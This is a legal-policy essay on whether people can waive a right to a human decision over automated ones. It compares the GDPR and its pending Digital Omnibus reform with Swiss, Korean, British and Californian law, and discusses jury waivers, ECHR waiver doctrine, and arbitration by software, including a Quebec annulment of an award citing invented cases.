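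European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. In March, EDRi (2026) warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first prediction seems right, at least for contracts, because the amendment is meant to make automation easier. Whether human intervention becomes a formality depends on how banks staff it. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would still apply, but a bank with many more automated refusals to review might give each one only five minutes. EDRi also objected that the package would let companies refuse more requests for access to personal data. A borrower who can't find out what data about her the software used will have trouble contesting its decision.

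The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. They opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have removed several of the Commission's amendments, including the one to the structure of Article 22.

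But the idea remained in recital 38. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the recital's opening. The Commission had stressed that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, while the June text starts with the person's right not to be subject to them. It keeps the Commission's main point, that a company is not prevented from automating a decision necessary for a contract just because a human could make it. The draft also keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

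A recital explains a law but does not bind as an article does. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed in June that much of what remained of the GDPR reform had moved into recitals and guidance from the European Data Protection Board. Courts will not use a recital to contradict an article, but they do use recitals to interpret vague words such as "necessary". The authorities based their strict reading on the comparison with less intrusive methods that recital 38 would restrict. A bank could cite the recital against their guidelines with a fair chance of winning. If the June wording becomes law, the borrower may lose much of her claim to have a human decide first, whether or not the article changes.

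The Council took four more months to agree. In late June the presidency dropped the item from the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. A second attempt failed on 7 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that ambassadors approved a 179-page mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October. The last round of bargaining was mostly about trade secrets, and the late change he reports to the GDPR part requires the Commission to study the burden on small companies. The member states' view of automated decisions has therefore probably not changed much since June. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

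The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. It may still change, as Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file, and the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the present Article 22 applies, and a bank that could use a loan officer will usually need the borrower's consent to decide without one.

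## Laws that allow a fuller waiver and laws that forbid one

Under the GDPR, a borrower can waive the right to have a human make the first decision, but not the right to human review. Switzerland's *Federal Act on Data Protection* (2020) lets her waive both. Under South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act*, a person who consents loses a right to refuse automated decisions but keeps the right to an explanation. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows most automated decisions without anyone's consent. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, its 2016 directive on data that police and criminal courts use, and the California Consumer Privacy Act are at the strict end.

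| Law | What consent removes | What survives | Who may not rely on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The ban on automating the decision | Human review, a chance to comment and a way to contest | Usually public authorities |
| Switzerland, Article 21 | Notice that software decided, the chance to comment and human review | The right to learn the logic behind the decision | The Act excludes nobody by name |
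| South Korea, Article 37-2 | The right to refuse the decision | An explanation, and a reply to points the person raises | The article excludes nobody by name |
| United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D | Only the restriction on using sensitive data | Information, a chance to comment, human review and a way to contest | Public authorities and employers, in most cases, on the regulator's draft guidance |
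| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Nothing | A human decision on closing or suspending an account | Platforms |
| EU police data directive, Article 11 | Nothing | Human intervention wherever a law authorises automation | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Nothing, if the consent is a contract term | An opt-out or an appeal to a human | Any business the Act covers |

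### Switzerland lets people give up the review

The Swiss act, in force since September 2023, does not ban automated decisions. Article 21 requires an organisation to tell a person when software alone has made a decision that has legal consequences for her or considerably harms her. She can then give her point of view and ask for a human to review the decision. If she has explicitly consented to the automation, the organisation does not have to notify her, hear her view or provide a human review.

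Suppose a Swiss bank gives a borrower who waives review the money it saves, about 5.56 euros on the earlier figures. On the same figures, review saves a wrongly refused borrower 500 euros on average, so she gains from the waiver only if her chance of a wrongful refusal is below about 1.1%. A borrower with a steady salary and a clean record may well be under that. The average creditworthy applicant, with a 4% chance, would give up protection worth 20 euros in return for 5.56 euros. Swiss law allows both the sensible waiver and the mistaken one, while EU law prevents both.

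Other provisions limit such waivers. Under Article 6, consent is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily, for one or more specific instances and with appropriate information. A waiver covering every decision for ten years would probably fail that test. Article 27 of the Swiss Civil Code also stops people from surrendering their freedom to a degree that violates the law or morality, a rule close to Mill's view of slavery contracts.

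The Act protects the right to information more strictly than the right to review. Anyone can ask whether software made a decision about them and what logic it used, and they should normally get an answer free of charge within 30 days. Nobody may waive this right in advance under Article 25. After a refusal, the borrower can find out why the software turned her down, correct any wrong data and apply again, but she can't make the bank reconsider.

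The words "in advance" are sensible, because she cannot tell before the decision whether she will want the information. But she cannot tell whether she will want a review either, so by the same reasoning she should not be able to waive review in advance. A defender of the Swiss rule could reply that she needs the information first to know that anything has gone wrong. That justifies protecting information more strongly, but not leaving review without similar protection. Although she cannot waive her right to the information in advance, the bank can sometimes withhold it because of its own overriding interests, as long as it doesn't pass her data to third parties.

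Article 1 gives the Act's purpose as protecting people's "personality and fundamental rights". Swiss law treats consent as a justification for intruding on someone's personality, and Article 31 repeats this rule for personal data. If the right to a human decision exists to give people control, letting them waive it entirely makes sense against a private lender, but less sense against the state. The exception for consent also covers federal bodies, and the Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's warning about consent given to public authorities. If someone whose rent is due waives human review to get a quick decision from a federal office, he can challenge the waiver only by arguing that he did not sign it voluntarily.

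Article 21 also exempts contract decisions that grant the person's request, so a borrower whose application succeeds may get neither notice nor review, even without having consented. Bygrave gives the example of a customer who is satisfied with a loan but could have had a larger one on better terms. Under Article 21, that customer would be unlikely to find out.

### South Korea removes the right to refuse

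Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, added in March 2023, lets a person refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects her rights or duties. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, a decision is fully automated if a system makes the final decision without substantive human intervention. If a person refuses, the organisation must either drop the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason not to. The *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*, in KLRI's translation, gives the organisation 30 days to respond and lets it extend that twice by up to 30 days if it has good reason.

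She has no right to refuse if the organisation used her data with her consent, under a statute or for a contract. She can still ask for an explanation, which normally has to cover the result, the main kinds of data and how they affected the decision. She can also submit her views, and the organisation must consider whether it can take them into account, then tell her the outcome. But the decree does not require a human to explain the decision or consider her views, so software might do both.

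The consent required is also less specific than in Switzerland. Article 37-2 refers to people's ordinary consent to the collection and use of their data, not to separate consent to a decision by software. On a plain reading, a person could lose the right to refuse by ticking a box about data. Korean law does require organisations to present each request for consent separately and clearly, and to disclose publicly that they make automated decisions. But Korea's data protection regulator reported in 2023 that 62.2% of the public do not read consent notices in detail. Someone who loses the right this way has hardly waived it, because she may not know that she had it or that ticking the box would affect it.

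The Korean legislature gave dignity as a reason. The Act aims to protect people's freedom and rights and to realise their dignity and value, and the Constitutional Court has recognised a right to control one's own personal information since 2005. This idea of dignity as empowerment explains why consent should count, but it supports the rule only if people actually control what they give up. Asking people separately about automation would fit that reason better than the present rule does.

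The borrower and the welfare claimant mostly fall outside Article 37-2. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* states that the Credit Information Act takes precedence for credit scoring without staff. That act lets a borrower ask for an explanation, submit information in her favour and request a new calculation. She could submit the letter about her weeks in hospital, though the same software might recalculate her score.

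Automatic rulings by administrative authorities come under the Framework Act on Administration instead. An authority may fully automate a ruling if a statute provides for it, but not if the ruling involves discretion. The claimant's consent is irrelevant in both cases. This seems a good limit. A caseworker can add little beyond checking the figures when a benefit depends only on the claimant's age and contributions, but if it depends on whether he faces hardship, somebody has to judge that, even if he wants to be paid quickly.

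### Britain mostly does not ask

Section 80 of the British act came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. An organisation can now let software alone make most significant decisions, even if the person has not consented, no contract requires it and no statute authorises it. The organisation still needs a legal basis for using the data, but its own legitimate interests can provide one. A British borrower therefore has no general right to have a loan officer make the initial decision, and so has nothing to waive at that stage.

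Consent still matters for sensitive data. A decision based even partly on health data can be fully automated in only two cases. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based. In the second, a contract makes the decision necessary or a law authorises it, and the use of the data serves a substantial public interest. A bank could hardly claim such an interest for an ordinary loan, so if the borrower sends in her hospital letter, the bank needs her explicit consent before software alone can decide on the basis of it. Otherwise a loan officer has to take a meaningful part in the decision.

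Every significant automated decision also requires four safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even if she consents to the decision. Ministers can add to them by regulation but cannot amend the article that lists them. Human review therefore looks as hard to waive in Britain as in the EU.

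Ministers could also weaken the protection through their power to define, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they decided that a glance at the score was enough, a decision made that way would no longer count as automated, and the borrower would lose the safeguards without having waived anything.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026. One chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention afterwards. Its standards for the reviewer are similar to those in the European authorities' guidelines, but it adds that spot checks do not satisfy the duty because the person has not asked for them. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data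 covered and which risk factors the system identified.

The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) advises public authorities and employers to avoid relying on consent, because people may feel unable to refuse. It also says that asking for consent is misleading if the organisation would go ahead anyway. In its example, an employer expecting many applications wants to automate shortlisting. The employer considers relying on its legitimate interests instead, because its power over applicants would make their consent doubtful.

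This means the applicants don't have to tick a meaningless box, but it gives them no more choice than before. They still have a right to object when an organisation relies on legitimate interests or a public task, though the organisation can override an objection if its reasons are strong enough. They have no such right when the organisation relies on a contract.

The guidance is still unfinished. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. Regulations that took effect that month require a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Vaswani and Leiu, 2026), and the guidance will feed into it. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the commission's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming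 on 13 November.

The case for the British approach is that automation is often useful and later safeguards can catch its mistakes. This argument works well if the right is meant to ensure accuracy, but poorly if the right exists because being judged by a machine is itself degrading. A later apology or corrected result would not change the fact that a machine judged the person first.

### Closing a courier's account

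The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. Software may recommend closing an account, but a courier cannot waive the requirement that a human make the decision. Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of automated decisions and to a review, with an answer within two weeks.

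The legislators disregarded consent because power between platforms and workers is unequal. According to the directive's preamble, platform workers often have no free choice and cannot refuse consent without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on consent at all to process workers' data. This is plausible, since a courier who depends on one app for his income will accept nearly any terms. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), argue that work contracts and terms of service already cannot waive the GDPR's right to human intervention. The directive goes further by also protecting the first decision.

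Unequal power explains why the courier's consent should not count, but not why a human has to close his account while software can assign his deliveries. The platform has as much power over him in both cases. The cost of human decisions and the severity of the consequences explain the difference better. Suppose a platform has 50,000 couriers and closes 1,000 accounts a year. If each closure takes 20 minutes of an employee's time at 30 euros an hour, human decisions cost 10,000 euros a year, or 20 cents per courier. If each courier receives ten delivery offers a day, the platform makes half a million offers daily, and spending one minute on each would take more than 8,000 hours. A closed account can end a courier's income, while he can usually make up for one bad delivery offer.

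The rule also covers short suspensions. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver seems drunk, the platform needs a person on duty to suspend him. This is reasonable to ask of a large company, but a small one may find it expensive. A courier who thinks the local manager is prejudiced might prefer that software decide. The directive denies him that choice, though he can have the manager's decision reviewed.

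A bigger danger is that the human does nothing useful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's employees played little more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts. Article 10 therefore requires platforms to have enough trained staff with the authority to override the software, and protects them from punishment for doing so. These staff still work for the platform, so their involvement does little to reduce the inequality that troubled the legislators. Workers' representatives may do more to reduce it, and the directive involves them in evaluating the systems at least every two years. Clifford and colleagues similarly value the right to human intervention as a way for workers to take part in decisions about how platforms treat them.

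EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so in a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on it in a lawsuit against a private platform. Until his country acts, he has to rely on the GDPR and existing national employment law.

### Police and criminal courts

Only a law can lift the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 11 of the police data directive. The preamble explains that consent is not enough because someone who must comply with a legal obligation has no genuine choice, so his agreement does not show what he wants. This reasoning is convincing for a suspect whom the police order to hand over his phone, but less so for a defendant who asks for an automated verdict himself, though he may be asking because he is in custody.

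The same preamble lets countries provide by law that people can agree to some kinds of data processing, such as a DNA test in an investigation or an electronic tag that monitors their location. This leaves legislatures to decide when consent given to the police counts. A country could pass a law authorising automated traffic fines only for motorists who request them, provided it guaranteed human intervention. Without such a law, a motorist's request would not be enough.

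The limits on police authority seem a better reason for this rule than the pressure on suspects. The police get their powers from the law, and a suspect cannot give them new ones by signing a form, even if he is calm and well advised. This also explains why the directive has no exception for defendants who choose freely.

Since February, by contrast, Britain's rules for the police have restricted only fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, and explicit consent is one way to lift the restriction. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's advice to other public authorities that people often are not free to refuse them consent. But it may seldom matter, because the police can rely on a legal authorisation instead of consent.

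Another British rule protects suspects whatever they agree to. The police may withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. Suspects do not have to ask for this and may not know about the decision, so the duty cannot sensibly depend on their choice.

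### California voids the contract but allows silence

The California Consumer Privacy Act voids any contract term that purports to waive or limit a consumer's rights under it. The state has given two reasons for protecting those rights so strongly. The Act's findings cite the 1972 vote that added privacy to the "inalienable" rights in California's constitution. Proposition 24, a set of amendments voters approved in 2020, adds that people can't easily tell what their data are worth to a business, so they can't bargain effectively. This second reason describes a market failure, so it would apply even if privacy had nothing to do with dignity.

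Consumers can still choose not to use these rights. The ban on waiver expressly leaves them free not to request information and not to opt out of the sale of their data. Feinberg also distinguished waiving a right from not using it, and in Pino's terms the right is inalienable in possession but not in exercise.

California's regulations mainly give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A flat-hunter who wants a quick automated answer from a letting company can get one by not opting out. The ban on waiver only stops the company from making her agree in advance not to opt out. California's wording is much stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which accepts explicit consent, but someone who prefers an automated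 decision has less to do in California.

A business can usually avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The flat-hunter can then get human review but cannot insist that a person decide first. If the company made her sign away the appeal, it would lose this exception and have to offer the opt-out.

The borrower would get much less from these rules, even though they mention lending, because the Act excludes data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, covers. That law covers most of what a bank collects for a personal loan.

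California also forbids a business to charge consumers a different price for exercising their rights unless the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data to the business. Suppose the flat-hunter opts out and an employee spends 50 dollars' worth of time on her application, while her data are worth 2 dollars to the company. The rule seems to allow a surcharge of about 2 dollars. If one applicant in ten opts out, the company could recover the rest by charging every applicant about 5 dollars more.

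This limit makes sense for the sale of data, where a person who opts out costs the business whatever her data would have earned. It fits human decisions poorly, because their main cost is an employee's time, which doesn't depend on the value of the data. California may still be right to make all applicants share that cost, but the reason would have to be that nobody should pay extra to deal with a person, and a market failure in personal data doesn't show that.

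The market failure is also a better reason for voiding advance waivers than for voiding settlements, because someone looking for a flat who has already been refused can judge what she is offered for dropping her appeal. Read literally, the ban covers settlements too, because it applies to contracts "of any kind". But a court might well read it more narrowly and let her settle, which the voters' reason would support.

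## Agreeing to do without a human judge or arbitrator

Criminal procedure lets a defendant waive many protections, sometimes including the trial itself, but EU data protection law does not let him consent to an automated verdict. The parties to a civil dispute can replace the public judge with an arbitrator, a private person whose decision binds them. The limits on these waivers suggest how courts would treat someone who agreed to let software decide.

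### Juries, pleas and the prosecutor's consent

In October 1927, a week into an American trial for conspiring to bribe a prohibition agent, one of the twelve jurors fell seriously ill. The defendants and the prosecution agreed to continue with eleven, who returned a guilty verdict the next day. The defendants appealed, arguing that they had lacked the power to agree to this.

In *Patton v. United States* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court held that criminal defendants could waive a jury. The Court saw no real difference between giving up one juror and giving up all twelve, so it had to decide whether a defendant could do without a jury altogether. That depended on whether the Constitution made the jury part of "the frame of government" or only guaranteed it to the accused, who could then waive it. A federal appeals court had earlier held that an accused may not waive "that which concerns both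 himself and the public". The Supreme Court disagreed because it found that English and colonial lawyers had regarded the jury as a privilege that protected the accused from the King and from biased judges. Courts had refused such waivers when the accused could not testify, had no lawyer in felony cases and, if convicted, lost titles his heirs would have inherited, but those conditions no longer existed.

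The Court also reasoned that if the public interest does not stop a defendant from pleading guilty and having no trial at all, it can hardly stop him from choosing one form of trial over another. This argument seems weaker for an automated verdict. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the charge, and an American judge must still check that the plea is voluntary and has some basis in fact. Software may convict a defendant who chose it but denies the charge. That conviction rests entirely on the procedure, so the public has more reason to care what the procedure is.

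Under *Patton*, a defendant can waive a jury only if the prosecution and the judge agree, and the judge should be more cautious the more serious the crime. A defendant named Singer, accused of defrauding amateur songwriters, later challenged the need for the prosecution's consent. He had offered to give up a jury to shorten his trial, and the judge was willing, but the prosecution refused. A jury convicted him on 29 of 30 counts. In *Singer v. United States*, Chief Justice Warren (1965) rejected his challenge because the power to waive a right does not normally include a right to insist on its opposite. For example, a defendant can sometimes waive a public trial, but he cannot demand a private one. If the prosecution refuses his waiver, he gets an impartial jury, which is all the Constitution promised him. So even if a defendant could waive a human judge, he could not require the state to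 provide a machine.

Warren also described how medieval English courts needed a defendant's consent before a jury could try him. After a statute of 1275, they tortured those who refused until they consented or died, and some chose death because a conviction would have taken their families' land. Modern courts do not torture defendants into consenting, but a defendant who must wait months in a cell for a human judge is also under pressure from the state that is asking for his consent.

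American courts generally presume that people can waive their legal protections. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995) to a rule that keeps what a defendant says in plea negotiations out of his trial. Mezzanatto had agreed that the prosecutor could use his statements to contradict him if he testified, and the Court held him to the agreement. It presumed that people may voluntarily waive such rules unless Congress has indicated otherwise. But it added that some protections may be so fundamental to reliable fact-finding that a waiver would discredit the courts, and it cited an appeals court's remark that a conviction by a jury of twelve orangutans would be invalid even if the defendant had consented.

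The defendant also has to know what he is giving up. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that a trial judge should make sure a defendant knows what the right to a jury guarantees before he waives it. A judge can explain a jury in a few minutes, but she would find it harder to explain what she might notice about a witness that the software would miss.

### Twelve orangutans

In *U.S. v. Josefik* (1985), the Seventh Circuit heard an appeal by two men convicted of possessing stolen Scotch. Nine minutes after their jury began deliberating, a juror asked to leave because he had trouble hearing. The trial judge replaced him with an alternate she had discharged less than two hours earlier. The defendants' lawyers agreed to this, although the rules did not allow it. Judge Richard Posner thought that the replacement had done the defendants no harm and that they had waived any objection.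 But he added that there must be limits to waiver. If the parties agreed to a trial by twelve orangutans, he wrote, the conviction would be invalid whatever the defendant wanted, because "some minimum of civilized procedure is required by community feeling".

Whether this rules out a competent machine depends on why the orangutans are unfit to judge. The most obvious reason is that they cannot follow the evidence, so their verdict would be random. That objection does not apply to software that can read the whole file, answer the defendant's points and give reasons. Other objections would remain even if one orangutan could somehow pick out the guilty with 99% accuracy. The police might reasonably use it to find suspects, but most people would still not let it convict anyone, because it could not listen to the defendant, explain its choice or answer for a mistake. Software can now do a version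 of the first two, though its explanation may not match how it reached the verdict. It still cannot answer for a mistake as a judge can.

Posner's reason was based on what the community feels, not on accuracy or responsibility, and community feeling can change. Trial by ordeal and trial by battle were ordinary English procedure before juries replaced them. The Supreme Court warned in *Patton* that one generation's public policy may not be the next one's. If people came to trust automated verdicts more than human ones, Posner's reason would no longer count against automated verdicts and might count against human judges.

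Opinion has not moved that far, at least among judges. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that, after a Quebec judge's decision turned out to contain invented cases, the province's courts adopted guidelines under which judging remains the exclusive responsibility of judges. Judges there may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). India's Supreme Court published draft rules in June 2026 that require AI to stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" (quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*). Judges have a stake in whether machines replace them, but it would still be hard to argue today that an automated conviction for a serious crime meets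 the community's minimum.

The US Constitution also limits what litigants can agree to. Article III gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, partly to keep the courts independent of the other branches. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the Supreme Court said that litigants cannot cure a breach of that structure by consenting to it, because the structure serves "institutional interests that the parties cannot be expected to protect". The Court had rejected a similar view of juries in *Patton*. But in *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), it let parties consent to a final decision by a bankruptcy judge, who lacks life tenure, as long as judges with life tenure keep control of the process. By analogy, Congress might be able to let litigants choose to have software decide small civil claims under a judge's supervision, but it probably could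 not use their consent to take the cases away from judges altogether.

### The European test for a waiver

The European Court of Human Rights has a more explicit test for waiving rights under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Sejdovic v. Italy* (2006), the court held that a person may waive the guarantees of a fair trial, expressly or tacitly. The waiver must be unequivocal, come with minimum safeguards that match its importance, and not conflict with any important public interest.

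Italy had convicted Sejdovic of murder in his absence and sentenced him to more than twenty-one years in prison. The authorities could not find him and treated him as a fugitive. The court found a violation because they could not show that he knew enough about the charges to have given up his right to attend, and Italian law did not assure him of a new trial. A person can waive a right by his conduct only if he could have foreseen the consequences. A defendant who ignored a letter saying that software would decide his case unless he objected would therefore not clearly have waived his right to a human decision.

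*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) illustrates the public-interest condition. Schools in Ostrava had placed eighteen Roma children in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The government replied that the children's parents had consented. The parents had signed forms that someone else had filled in, which did not mention the alternatives or explain how the teaching differed. The court doubted that the parents had understood the consequences. It also held that, even with fully informed consent, nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination, because such a waiver would conflict with an important public interest.

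This makes the right unwaivable, to protect the rest of society as well as the children. Everyone in a town learns from segregated schools who is supposed to belong where, even if a few parents have agreed to the arrangement. A similar argument might apply to automated verdicts if mainly poor or minority defendants accepted them, for instance because they were more likely to be in custody awaiting trial.

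### Free and forced arbitration

Many parties to civil disputes already give up a public judge by agreeing to arbitration. They can choose an arbitrator who knows their industry, keep the dispute private and get a final decision sooner. Courts generally enforce the award and will not correct an arbitrator's ordinary mistakes of fact or law.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguished free from forced arbitration in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, received a two-year ban for alleged doping. To compete professionally, she had to accept the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. No statute required this, but her only alternative was to give up skating for a living, so the court held that she had not agreed freely. The arbitration therefore had to offer everything Article 6 guarantees, and it failed to do so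 because the arbitrators refused her a public hearing.

Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer, had to pay Chelsea about 17 million euros after the club dismissed him for taking cocaine. The court thought he had chosen arbitration freely, because football's rules had left him other options. But since he had objected to one of the arbitrators, he had not unequivocally given up his right to an impartial tribunal. The court nevertheless found no lack of impartiality. Agreeing to arbitration therefore does not mean agreeing to a biased arbitrator. Likewise, someone who agreed to let software settle a dispute with her bank would not have accepted software that the bank had trained on the disputes it won.

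American judges worry less about whether the parties agreed freely. In *Baravati v. Josephthal, Lyon & Ross*, Posner (1994) upheld an award of $180,000 to a broker whose former firm had defamed him. By then, firms in the industry had to put arbitration clauses in their employment contracts, so brokers had little more choice than Pechstein, but Posner treated the arrangement as an ordinary contract. He wrote that parties could agree to almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", by a panel of three monkeys. Nine years earlier he had been sure that trial by orangutans would be invalid, but he was now unsure whether trial by monkeys would be, at least in a dispute over money between private parties where nobody could go to prison.

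There is a good reason to allow waivers more freely in disputes about money. Suppose a subcontractor claims 20,000 euros from a builder. Human arbitration would cost the two firms 5,000 euros in total and automated arbitration 1,000, so each would save 2,000 by choosing the software. If the software gets five more cases in a hundred wrong, those errors cost whichever firm is in the right 1,000 euros on average, but the other firm gains the same amount. If each firm expects to be in the right about half the time, the errors cancel out in the long run and both are better off with the software. A criminal defendant cannot reason like this, because he will never be on the other side of a prosecution and other people's wrongful acquittals do not compensate him for a wrongful conviction.

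The argument is also weaker when one party is a bank. The bank writes the clause, chooses the software and has thousands of similar disputes, while the borrower will probably have one. Clauses that push consumers into arbitration are already suspect under EU law on unfair contract terms. It would be better to ask for the borrower's agreement after a dispute has arisen, as with a waiver of human review.

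### Whether the arbitrator can be software

In French domestic arbitration, only a natural person with full legal capacity can act as an arbitrator, under Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure, in force since 2011. If the parties name a company or an institution, it may organise the arbitration but not decide the case. The drafters were thinking of companies rather than computers, but the wording excludes both, and the parties cannot agree otherwise. But the code's rules on international arbitration do not repeat the requirement, so two foreign companies arbitrating in Paris could at least argue that it doesn't bind them.

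A separate French law, amended in 2019, covers online services for conciliation, mediation and arbitration. These services may not rely solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses such processing in part must tell the parties explicitly and get their express consent. It must also disclose the rules behind the processing and its main features to any party who asks. The parties can therefore agree to the use of software, but they cannot waive human involvement altogether. The wording leaves a gap because it covers only personal data, and a dispute between two companies over the thickness of steel plates may involve hardly any.

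The best-known AI arbitrator also involves a human. The American Arbitration Association launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only on paper. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* adds that it handles two-party disputes below a set value. Both parties must agree to use it. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The parties have therefore agreed to a human decision made with a great deal of AI help, provided the arbitrator really examines the draft. Arbitrators will always be tempted to do so quickly, since the service exists to save them time.

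No major arbitration institution appears to issue binding awards without human involvement. Start-ups have promoted AI arbitrators, which the parties agree to use in a contract clause before any dispute arises, but no court is known to have enforced an award made by software alone. Because arbitration is private, some such awards may exist without being publicly known. Many online marketplaces let software settle refund complaints, but a dissatisfied customer can usually still sue.

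Two companies could also avoid the word "award" by promising in their contract to pay whatever sum the software calculates, much as a buyer and seller may agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the faster procedure for enforcing awards. A human judge would then be available if something had gone badly wrong. This may be sensible while nobody has much experience with such systems.

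### An award with imaginary precedents

In 2026 a Canadian court had to decide what happens when parties choose a human arbitrator and get software instead. Centre de Santé Osman, a private provider of adult care in Montreal, claimed about 1.2 million dollars from a public health authority for a period when its beds were available but not paid for. In August 2025 an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten dismissed the claim. The contract required written notice within 90 days, and the centre had given notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay.

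The arbitrator's reasoning cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled his award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning.

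Quebec law does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment, but it does list failure to follow the agreed procedure. The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person make the decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret. He may use research assistants, translators and software, but he must remain responsible for the result. Since every authority supporting this arbitrator's own analysis was fictitious, the court concluded that he had delegated his power to decide and had not checked the output.

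The award may have been legally correct. The court rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. It still annulled the award, because the invented cases were central to the reasoning and a proper check might have changed the arbitrator's mind. Osman had agreed to be bound by a particular person's judgment and had not received it, so the annulment protects something other than accuracy.

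False citations are not conclusive evidence that the arbitrator delegated his decision. He might have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for cases to support him, which would be bad research but still his own decision. The court's point about writing partly answers this, since an arbitrator who does not work through the reasons never tests his conclusion. But false citations will become a less useful test for delegation as the software improves. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. If the arbitrator had used a better model, it would have cited real cases, and Osman might never have known. An American petition, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* describes, also accuses an arbitrator of using AI to draft his award.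 Parties who care about this should require arbitrators to disclose how they use AI, because they cannot count on detecting it themselves.

The Quebec Superior Court also listed general risks of AI in judging, including bias, breaches of confidentiality and loss of public trust. It thought that programs were too rigid for discretionary decisions because they follow programmed logic towards a predetermined result. This criticism fits older software better than current language models, which are more likely to be unpredictable than rigid. The concern about public trust is stronger, but it applies more to courts than to private disputes, which the parties may want to keep confidential.

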